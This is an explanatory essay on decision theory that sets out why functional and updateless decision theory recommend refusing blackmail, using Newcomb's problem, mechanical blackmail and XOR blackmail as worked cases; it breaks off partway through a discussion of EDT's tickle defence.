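# Why Functional and Updateless Decision Theory Refuse Blackmail

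## Threats, predictions and four decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. The main theories agree about nearly every ordinary choice, but they disagree in a small class of cases where someone has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. Blackmail can be such a case, because a blackmailer who wants money has little reason to threaten a person she expects to refuse.

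Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two recent theories that address such cases. Dai (2009) sketched UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the online discussion forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) worked out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that studies the theory of rational agents. A follower of either theory considers not only what paying would achieve once the letter has arrived, but also what results from being the sort of agent who pays or the sort who refuses. In the standard examples she refuses, because a threatener who foresees the refusal does not make the threat.

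People often shorten this to "refuse all blackmail", which overstates the argument. The argument assumes that the threatener makes the threat only if she expects payment, and that she has not committed to her own conduct first. Her expectation must also depend on the target's decision and be accurate enough. The target, in turn, must accept that it should still follow the best policy after the threat has arrived. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, the agent pays when the threatener predicts badly enough.

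### A threat as a short game

The simplest version of a threat has two moves. The threatener goes first and either demands payment under threat of harm or leaves the target alone. If she threatens him, the target either pays the demand (c) or refuses and suffers the harm (D). D is larger than c, since otherwise he would have no motive to pay. Carrying out the harm also leaves the threatener worse off by k, through effort, legal risk or scandal.

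| Course of play | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | −c | +c |
| Threat, target refuses | −D | −k |

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backward from the last move. Once the threat has been made, the target must lose either c or D, so he pays c, the smaller loss. The threatener can predict this, and she prefers c to nothing, so she makes the threat. If c is $1,000 and D is $1,000,000, the target ends up $1,000 poorer, even though paying saved him $999,000 once he had been threatened.

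If only his last move changed, so that he would refuse to pay, the threatener would lose k if she threatened him and nothing if she didn't, so she would leave him alone. He would keep all his money and never have to refuse. She made the original threat because he was ready to pay, although paying was sensible enough once he had been threatened.

The strategies "refuse if threatened" and "do not threaten" form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Standard game theory still rejects this equilibrium because it is not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection requires every planned move to be the best one available if its turn actually came, and refusing fails that test once a threat has been made. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes dropping this requirement as part of the idea behind UDT. Its example shows that dropping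 the requirement can also justify carrying out a threat. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a little anyway. Under UDT, she can be right to go after him at a loss to herself, provided Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who follows through.

The two-move game leaves out a third decision, whether to carry out the harm once the target has refused. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) focuses on that decision. On his definition, a sincere threat commits the threatener to a retaliation that would leave both parties worse off than if she held back. In his example, two farmers maintain a lane together. One proposes to stop contributing, since the other needs the lane and will look after it anyway. The other threatens to let it go to ruin. If the first farmer stops regardless, the second would still rather mend the lane alone than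 do without it, and so has every reason not to carry out the threat. The table assumes that the harm follows automatically from refusal. Without that assumption, a target could often refuse because the threatener is bluffing, and explaining the refusal would not require a new decision theory.

### Acts, policies, predictions and precommitments

An act is what an agent does on one occasion, given what she has observed, such as wiring the money this afternoon. A policy is a rule that specifies an act for every observation she might make. "Pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened" are both policies, and a target can have either without ever receiving a threat.

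The threatener predicts the target's policy more than his act. When she wonders whether he would pay, she has not yet made a threat, so she is trying to predict how he would respond to an event that may never happen. She doesn't need brain scans or a perfect simulation to do this. A guess based on his reputation is also a prediction, though perhaps not one good enough to support the argument.

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time comes. Gauthier discusses an extreme example, the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he then believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin makes you miserably ill for a day but does no lasting damage. By morning the money has either been deposited or not, so drinking gains you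 nothing. Gauthier imagines a couch with bonds for your hands and feet, a tube from the vial to your mouth, and a time lock that opens at eight. He argues that anyone who would spend a night on that couch for a million dollars should think it better still to make up her mind and drink. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent acts as she would ideally have precommitted to act, without having to bind herself in advance.

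### Four ways of imagining a different choice

All four theories are forms of expected utility theory. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the option with the highest total. The theories differ over what she should imagine changing when she imagines choosing differently. In the formulas below, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, a is an act, and E is expected value.

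Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

The vertical bar stands for ordinary conditioning. She supposes she has learnt that she performs the act and revises all her beliefs to match, including beliefs about things the act cannot influence.

Causal decision theory (CDT) restricts her to effects. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, a talk by one of its leading defenders, puts the rule this way: choose actions that causally promote good outcomes, even when performing them indicates bad outcomes that they do not cause. In the notation that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

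CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The "do" operator changes the act by fiat, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the world as it was.

An FDT agent performs the same surgery in a different place. She treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function, one that takes beliefs and observations in and gives an act out, and she asks which output would give the best results wherever that output matters:

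FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence as well as physical causation. The two theories also use the observation x differently. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on x and then evaluates her acts. For an FDT agent, x is an input to the function and determines which of the function's outputs she is choosing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the theory as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

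UDT goes straight to policies. The agent picks the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account, and then follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the calculation, which looks like this with f for a policy and h for a complete way that history might go:

UDT: find the f that maximises the sum, over all h, of M(f, h) × U(h); then, on observing x, do f(x)

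M(f, h) is the probability of history h if the agent implements policy f, and U(h) is the value of that history. The agent uses her observation only at the last step, to look up what her policy prescribes.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has already left. The agent may take both boxes or box B alone.

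The EDT agent first supposes she has learnt that she took only box B. The box is then 99% likely to be full, so she expects $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 here, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same calculation for FDT.) If she supposes instead that she has learnt she took both boxes, box B has a 1% chance of being full, so she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B.

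The CDT agent reasons that her choice now cannot affect whether box B is full. If p is the probability that it is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds box B empty and wins $11,000 on average.

The FDT agent sets the output of her decision function to "one box" and lets everything that depends on that output change with it. This includes both her act and the prediction, because the predictor modelled the same function. Her expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 if she sets the output to "both", so she takes one box. The UDT agent learns nothing beforehand that bears on the choice, so her policies reduce to "take one" and "take both". These have the same two expected payoffs, so she also takes one box.

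Three of the theories agree in this case, but EDT does so for a different reason, and a second case separates it from the others. In the smoking lesion problem, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because abstaining would not remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an earlier test of Yudkowsky's for telling the two problems apart, in which a CDT agent is offered a binding precommitment in each. She would gladly bind herself to one box before the predictor makes her prediction, but she would reject a pledge not to smoke because it would do nothing for her health. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the lesion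 case because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. They prefer to make the point against EDT with a puzzle called XOR blackmail.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use *subjunctive dependence* to distinguish a predictor from a lesion. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, meaning that both would have behaved differently had its output been different. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be nearly certain that the other does too. The calculators agree because they compute the same sum, not because any signal passes between them.

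Ordinary causation is a special case of this dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down the calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not qualify. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The dependence can hold despite some error. The chance that a cosmic ray flips a digit makes one display a less reliable guide to the other, but still a useful one. Much the same is true of a predictor who models an agent imperfectly, or a threatener who has a fair idea of how her target makes decisions.

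The difficulty lies in the words "had its output been different". If a function returns "refuse" on a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To weigh her options, the FDT agent has to imagine a logical impossibility, and there is no settled account of how to reason about those. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula requires the graph G as an input, and they have no general method for inferring its logical links from observation. They take some comfort in the fact that mathematicians reason easily about whether an unproved conjecture is false, even though either it or its denial is probably a contradiction. Critics object much more strongly, and the problem affects how one should model a threatener who is merely guessing.

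### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Newcomb's problem does not bring out the last difference between the theories, because the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses. A variant by Gary Drescher repairs that by making box B transparent as well. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave box A behind. An agent now has four policies. With a 1% chance that the predictor errs, their average results are these:

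| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

The UDT agent adopts the policy in the first row, so she leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million. EDT and CDT agents who see the million compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The predictor expects this, so these agents almost always see an empty box. A target who has received a threat is in a similar position to an agent who sees a full box, because whether he is threatened may depend on how he would respond.

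FDT gives the same answer as UDT, even though the published formula selects an act for one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, but left it out to simplify the exposition because the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. An example on LessWrong shows how it can matter. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and he pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent who chooses a policy picks $20 for both outcomes, but one who settles each answer separately may expect her counterpart to say $10 and therefore say $10 herself. Dai's original 2009 theory has this flaw, and the published FDT formula seems vulnerable to it too.

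The distinction between choosing an answer and choosing a policy hardly matters for a single threat, because the only answer that matters is the one the target would give if the threat came. There is also a disagreement about method. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Soares reported that Dai does not endorse FDT's graph surgery and hopes for something closer to EDT's conditioning, applied to logical uncertainty.

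### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind these theories are older than their names. Gauthier argued in 1994 that a way of deliberating is rational if employing it makes one's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. He suggested in passing that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance". Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, takes such a view to an extreme case. Two people share a desert island, one tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming a person who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens him anyway, over a coconut. By Parfit's account, Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die, but later revised his view. Dai's 2009 post grew out of discussions on LessWrong,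 where readers were waiting for Yudkowsky to publish his own "timeless decision theory". Its first worked example was counterfactual mugging, in which an agent who has just lost a coin toss hands over $100 because, had she won, a predictor would have paid her $10,000 if it expected her to pay on losing. Christopher Meacham's "Binding and its Consequences" and Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* followed in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares list both among the forerunners of FDT. They credit Soares and Benja Fallenstein's "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" (2015) with the two blackmail problems that much of the later argument concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares published their own paper in 2017, and in the same year Soares and Levinstein described FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. The journal version of Soares and Levinstein's paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*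 (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

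## Mechanical blackmail and the argument for refusing

Most of the argument starts from a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A threatener has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a computer program that, once started, will publish the information on the internet unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program herself. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to risk incriminating herself. She predicts the target perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she foresees that he would pay on receiving a blackmail letter. The program then sends the letter automatically. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

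### Why there is a machine

A target of ordinary blackmail can hope that the threatener is bluffing. Once he has refused, publishing gains her nothing, and here it would ruin her as well, so a sensible threatener who still had the choice would keep quiet. Gauthier's farmer had the same problem when he threatened to let the lane go to ruin. The program removes the choice, because by the time the target reads the letter, the threatener can no longer stop the publication. Refusing is then certain to cost him $1,000,000. If refusing is still right, the reason cannot be that she might back down.

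The program commits her to the harm, but she is not committed to starting it. She chooses whether to start it after making her prediction, and the target's way of deciding can affect her choice only through that prediction. A threatener who had also bound herself to blackmail everyone, whatever she predicted, would pose a different problem.

The blackmailer is cautious because the threatened damage would also fall on her. She could gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so she breaks even only when she is about 99.9% sure of payment. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question of whether anyone could be that sure by making her infallible, and they let her make mistakes only after working through that case.

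### Carl, Eve and Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares give the letter to three characters, who each apply one theory's formula exactly. Carl follows CDT, Eve follows EDT and Fiona follows FDT.

Carl holds fixed everything that his act does not cause. The program is already running, and nothing he does now will change that, so he compares two results:

E(V | do(Act = pay), Obs = letter) = −$1,000

E(V | do(Act = refuse), Obs = letter) = −$1,000,000

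Carl pays, and so does Eve. If the predictor is perfect, a letter followed by a refusal has probability zero, so Eve cannot condition on it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, the agent ignores any act with probability zero, which leaves paying as Eve's only option. If the predictor has even a tiny chance of error, Eve can condition on refusing, and she then compares the same two figures as Carl.

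Both of them are right that $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, but their problem began earlier. The threatener can follow Carl's reasoning as easily as he can, so she knew it was safe to start the program. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT and EDT thus give blackmailers an incentive to exploit people who follow these theories.

Fiona's model contains two variables for her decision function, one for its output when she has a letter and one for its output when she has none. The threatener's prediction depends on the first output. The prediction determines whether the program runs, and so which of the two outputs controls what Fiona does.

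Fiona first sets the output for the letter to "pay". The threatener foresees payment and starts the program, the letter arrives, and she wires the money. Then she sets the same output to "refuse". The threatener foresees a refusal and does not start the program. No letter comes, so the other variable determines what she does, and she goes about her day.

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = pay)) = −$1,000

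E(V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = refuse)) = $0

The agent refuses. In her second hypothetical, nobody ever acts on the output "refuse", which affects the outcome only because the blackmailer predicted it.

The same reasoning can make Fiona pay. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Carl and Eve would see nothing to gain by paying once they were safe, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. Fiona gets the lift and pays. A driver who rescues only people she expects to pay and a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay both act on a forecast, and Fiona picks the output that leaves her better off, given that the forecast depends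 on it.

### What the letter is for

Fiona seems to ignore the evidence, because she is holding the letter but one of the two worlds she compares has no letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Fiona does respond to the letter, because it determines which of the two variables she sets. But she does not use it to rule out the worlds in which it never came. Carl does, and so he rules out the only world in which refusing looks attractive.

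In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) locate this difference more exactly by splitting FDT into two parts. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a whole decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed. The other is a logical notion of causation that fills the role of subjunctive dependence. They find that updatelessness alone explains FDT's behaviour in the Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. Updateless versions of CDT and EDT also leave the $1,000 behind, while all the versions that update take both boxes.

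Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses blackmail for the same reason that she takes one transparent box, so whatever separates one-boxers from two-boxers in that problem should also separate agents who refuse blackmail from agents who pay. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, the case for refusing need not depend on FDT's weakest point, its need to reason about a function returning an output that it cannot return. When the threatener forms her prediction by studying the target's rule for deciding, that rule is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction, and an updateless agent with an ordinary causal model will refuse.

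Choosing a rule leads an agent to refuse only if she also does not update on the letter's arrival. If she took it as given that the letter had come before choosing between "pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened", she would compare −$1,000 with −$1,000,000 and pay, as Carl does. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting rules changes what an agent does if she conditions on her observations.

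Yudkowsky and Soares's question is strange if the predictor is perfect. A target who would refuse never receives the letter, so asking what he should do with it means asking about a situation that his answer rules out. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, discusses this problem for a similar blackmail puzzle. The correspondent proposes that the best strategy at the outset is never to pay, but that paying becomes the best strategy once the letter has come. Soares denies the second claim. He says that any deterministic agent considers several options but will take only one, so the others were impossible all along. On his view, decisions have power because they make bad outcomes contradictory. He thinks an agent holding the letter should reason as if she did not yet know whether her situation was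 consistent, since a predictor has to imagine her holding it to find out what she would do.

Soares's co-author Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction, in which game theorists also reason about final moves that rational players would never reach. The comparison shows that reasoning about unreachable situations is respectable, but not what to do in them. In the two-move game, the target pays under backward induction.

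The perfect predictor also makes refusing look like a small sacrifice. Fiona reasons that refusing "corresponds to a world where I never get blackmailed", no letter comes, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that events have proved her right. Refusing is hard only when the threatener errs, because she then accepts a loss of $1,000,000 that she could have prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares have her refuse even then, so long as such errors are rare enough.

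### Counterfactual Blackmail and the choice of a policy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014, usually cited in its 2015 version) describes an earlier version of this case with larger sums, called Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificially intelligent agent has grown rich playing the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for predicting how such systems behave, gets hold of its source code. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and only a $100 million payment from the agent within that day will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only after becoming quite sure that the agent will pay.

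This version depends on the researcher's risk aversion. With $100 million to gain and $150 million to lose, a researcher who cared only about the average result would release the virus at anything over 60% confidence. The 2017 version doesn't need a risk-averse threatener, because the $1,000 demand is so small compared with the damage that any sensible threatener would be careful.

Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein compare this with the reasoning of a person deciding what sort of agent to build. The researcher will predict whether the agent would pay and blackmail it only if it would, so the person should build one that refuses. A builder who follows CDT reaches the same conclusion, because the agent's design causes the researcher's prediction. So with the same preferences, CDT favours building an agent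 that refuses, even though an agent that follows CDT pays.

Soares and Fallenstein call the builder's method *policy selection*, and UDT follows this method. In their example, an agent using it reasons that the best policy is to refuse if it sees the virus, and that it now sees the virus, so it refuses.

UDT's formula weights each possible history by its probability under a given policy. In mechanical blackmail, three histories are possible. The program never runs ($0), it runs and the target pays (−$1,000), or it runs and the target refuses (−$1,000,000). The second history has probability 1 under the policy of paying, and the first has probability 1 under the policy of refusing. The third, which determines Carl's choice, has probability zero under both policies and so carries no weight.

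Soares and Fallenstein also give a general reason why policy selection cannot do worse than updating. An agent that selects policies can always choose to respond to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always imitate a policy selector. The policy selector therefore does better whenever the two differ. This argument is sound as long as "better" means a higher average result, calculated before any observation. Once Carl has the letter, he can object that he no longer cares about that average.

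They add that the agent is in a sense acting as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was the researcher's prediction of itself. Taken literally, this suggests how a CDT agent could refuse without giving up CDT, since a simulated target's refusal really would cause the threatener to hold back. But whether he refuses can depend on what he already expects to do. Suppose the threatener predicts by running an exact simulation of the target, and the simulated target cares about the real one's money. If he expects to pay, he knows that both the simulation and the real target will read the letter, so he gives himself an even chance of being either. Refusing would then save $1,000 if he is the simulation and cost an extra $999,000 if he is real, so he pays. If he is certain that he would refuse, then no real letter ever comes, so he must be the simulation, and he refuses.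 Each expectation confirms itself, and CDT gives him no reason to start from the second. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a problem with two boxes in which, if the agent cannot randomise, no belief about its own choice will lead it by CDT to the policy that is best to adopt in advance.

### The argument in five premises

Both blackmail cases include substantial assumptions. Let r be the probability that a target whose policy is to refuse receives a threat, and q the probability for a target whose policy is to pay. If D is the harm and c the demand, a refuser loses r × D on average and a payer loses q × c, so refusing is the better policy when r × D is smaller than q × c. Mechanical blackmail sets r to 0 and q to 1, so the refuser loses nothing and the payer loses $1,000. The general argument for refusing needs five premises.

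1. *The threatener makes the threat only if she expects payment.* An unconditional threatener, who threatens people whatever she expects of them, threatens refusers as often as payers. Then r equals q, and because D is larger than c, paying is the better policy.

2. *Her expectation depends on the target's decision.* She might have an expectation and still be insensitive to him. If she judges by his income, or by what most people do, his being a refuser changes nothing and r again equals q. The expectation must track his rule for responding to a threat.

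3. *Her expectation is accurate enough.* It does not have to be perfect, but she must threaten refusers so seldom that r × D stays below q × c. If she errs more often than that, Fiona pays.

4. *She has not fixed her conduct first.* If she has already bound herself to go through with the threat whatever she learns about the target, her forecast no longer affects what she does, and his policy comes too late to influence her.

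5. *The target should follow the best policy even after the threat has arrived.* Without this premise, the comparison of r × D with q × c shows only that refusers fare better than payers on average. Carl agrees that they do, and he would advise anyone who still had time to become a refuser. The premise carries that advice over to someone who already has the letter.

It follows that the target should refuse, and that a threatener who foresees this will leave him alone.

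The wording of the prediction matters. Suppose the threatener predicted only whether the target would send her money, not whether he would send it on receiving the letter. If he is someone who pays when threatened, either prediction would come true, since she would threaten him and he would pay if she predicted payment, and she would leave him alone and he would send nothing if she didn't. The story would leave open whether he gets a letter. In other cases, an agent's rule can make every prediction false. As a general remedy, MacDermott and colleagues propose letting an accurate prediction depend on the agent's decision rule but never on the decision itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's wording already meets this condition.

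The description of mechanical blackmail stipulates the first four premises, so a philosopher who would pay in that case has to reject the fifth. Schwarz, a philosopher and critic of FDT, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares measure whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and this standard supports the fifth premise. In actual extortion the first four premises are not guaranteed to hold. A target may fully accept the fifth and still have good reason to pay, for instance because the threatener sent the same letter to ten thousand strangers and knows nothing about him.

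### Acting as one would have precommitted to act

Two arguments support the fifth premise directly. The first starts from Carl and Eve's agreement that they would pay for a binding precommitment to refuse if they knew the threatener was about to make her prediction. In mechanical blackmail they would pay up to $1,000, the amount they stand to lose without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The threatener cares about whether the money will come, so a refusal she can foresee deters her just as well whether the target has signed a contract or simply made up his mind.

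Binding oneself in advance also has drawbacks that simply acting as if bound avoids. The target has to think of the threat before the threatener does, binding can cost money, and nobody can sign a contract against every possible demand. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in the transparent-boxes problem, an agent who never bound herself, but acts as she would have wanted to commit to acting, does as well as one who did.

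Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. A blackmail target who follows CDT or EDT has a similar reason to make himself unreachable, since he cannot give in to a demand he cannot read, and a threatener who knows this has nothing to gain. Fiona, who follows FDT, has no reason to avoid the information in either case.

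The argument from precommitment is strongest on deterrence, which causal decision theorists need not dispute. It is weaker when it moves from a target who has bound himself, and so cannot pay, to one who has only resolved not to pay. The second target can still gain $999,000 by changing his mind, and the argument gives him no reason to hold firm except that it was good to be someone who would. Gauthier's toxin drinker is in the same position when he drinks although the money is already in his account.

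### A theory that endorses its own use

The other argument is that the correct theory of rational choice should recommend itself, and CDT does not. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a CDT agent can rewrite its own code before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the change will cause the copy to cooperate too. If it can rewrite its code only after the copying, it leaves the code alone and defects, because it can no longer change the copy. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but it counts the copy's cooperation as an effect of its choice only in the first.

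A CDT agent that expects blackmail and can alter its own code would likewise rewrite itself to refuse before the threatener had a chance to study it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this solves only part of the problem. The agent will adopt a rule that refuses threats based on future predictions, but it sees no benefit in refusing threats based on predictions that someone drew from its earlier code. Their Retro Blackmail case uses a threat of the second kind.

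Fiona does not want to change theories, even after receiving the letter. She reasons that if her decision function switched to CDT whenever a letter arrived, threateners would foresee this and send her more letters. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in all *fair* problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. The claim does not cover a threatener who harms people simply for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, so for now the claim rests on the cases they have tried.

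Self-endorsement is probably weaker evidence for a decision theory than it sounds. Fiona judges FDT using the hypotheticals that FDT tells her to construct, and a rule such as "never revise your rules" would pass a similar test. Failing the test is more informative, because a theory's defenders need to explain why its followers pay to escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares give priority to a simpler argument, that FDT agents get more of what they want. They say that even FDT's opponents should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted it, and that it would be odd if the correct theory were one whose textbooks they should hide from her for her own good.

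Some causal decision theorists accept the instability. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess, and Joyce in a 2015 conversation, as holding that it is rational to want one thing before the prediction and another after it. A target who takes this view buys the binding contract if someone offers it before the prediction, and otherwise wires the $1,000.

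## XOR blackmail, where the letter brings news but no threat

Carl and Eve both pay in mechanical blackmail, which leaves open whether CDT and EDT go wrong there for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein devised a second puzzle, XOR blackmail, in which Carl refuses along with Fiona and only Eve pays. The letter's sender wants money, but he did not cause the harm in question and does not offer to prevent it.

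In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether to believe it. A predictor who is greedy but famously honest finds out the truth and drafts a letter to her. He explains in it that he knows whether she has termites, and that he has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two statements is true:

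1. The rumor is false, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
2. The rumor is true, and she will not pay him when she gets the letter.

He then predicts how she would respond to the letter, and sends it only if exactly one of the statements is true. Programmers call this condition "exclusive or", or "XOR" for short. For now, suppose that his predictions are always right. The letter has arrived, and she must decide whether to pay.

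Yudkowsky has objected that the setup isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, and the puzzle is also called the "termite dilemma". He has a point, since a blackmailer makes the harm depend on the payment, whereas Eve's payment has no effect on whether her house has termites. The older name, "XOR blackmail", has stuck, perhaps because the predictor does end up with Eve's money.

### Four worlds, two at a time

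There are four possible worlds, since the house may or may not have termites and the letter may or may not come. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares points out that only two of them are consistent with an accurate predictor, and that the homeowner's policy determines which two.

| Her policy | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; she loses D | Letter; she loses c |
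| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; she loses D | No letter; she loses nothing |

Here D is the cost of the termites, c is the sum the predictor asks for, and p is the probability of termites before any letter arrives. On average a payer loses pD + (1 − p)c, and a refuser loses pD. The term pD appears in both because a payer's house is as likely to have termites as a refuser's. In return for the extra (1 − p)c, the payer receives the letter when her house is free of termites instead of when it has them.

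Soares and Fallenstein call the original version Evidential Blackmail. The agent plays the stock market, as in Counterfactual Blackmail, and has heard rumors about the head of a company it has invested in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who again has the agent's source code, finds out whether there will be a scandal and applies the same rule as the termite predictor, asking for $100 million. An agent whose policy is to pay therefore pays in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal, and loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million, or about $100.2 million on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses an average of $0.6 million, all of it from scandals.

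### Why Eve pays

Eve believes the letter. If she pays, the first statement is the true one, so she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, the second statement is true and she loses $1,000,000. Learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused, so she pays. By the same reasoning, she would pay any sum less than the full cost of the termites.

Her arithmetic is correct. *XOR Blackmail*, a lecture by Melas Kyriazi (2023), uses smaller numbers. Termites have a 10% chance of being present and cost $100 to remove, and the sender asks for $10. On average, a payer loses $19 and a refuser loses $10. But Melas Kyriazi then considers only people who have received the letter, and among them a payer loses $10 while a refuser loses $100.

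Suppose there are a hundred payers and a hundred refusers, and ten houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the ninety payers whose houses are clean and the ten refusers whose houses are not. Among the people who get letters, the payers are far better off because of how the predictor chose the recipients, not because paying protects a house. Counting everyone, including those who got no letter, payers lose an average of $1,900 and refusers $1,000.

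A defender of EDT can answer that the homeowner is not choosing for two hundred houses. Given her letter, either she pays and has no termites or she refuses and has them, and she would be mad to choose the second. The anonymous correspondent in MIRI's exchange was drawn to this argument. Soares replied that whatever she has learnt, paying amounts to burning $1,000, because it has no effect on the termites. He thinks she should not even tell herself "if I pay I will have no termites", because if the house is clean, it was clean before she decided to pay.

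Until the letter arrives, Eve agrees with Soares, because she calculates that a refuser loses (1 − p)c less on average than a payer. The trading agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million for a device that stopped it from answering the researcher. A predictor could also use this scheme on Eve repeatedly, with any misfortune that he can check and she can't.

### Self-knowledge does not save her

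Philosophers had long known that EDT agents tend to "manage the news", as David Lewis put it, and had worked out defences of EDT. The best known is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in 1984. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices how strongly she wants a cigarette already has whatever evidence that desire provides about the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT allows her to smoke.

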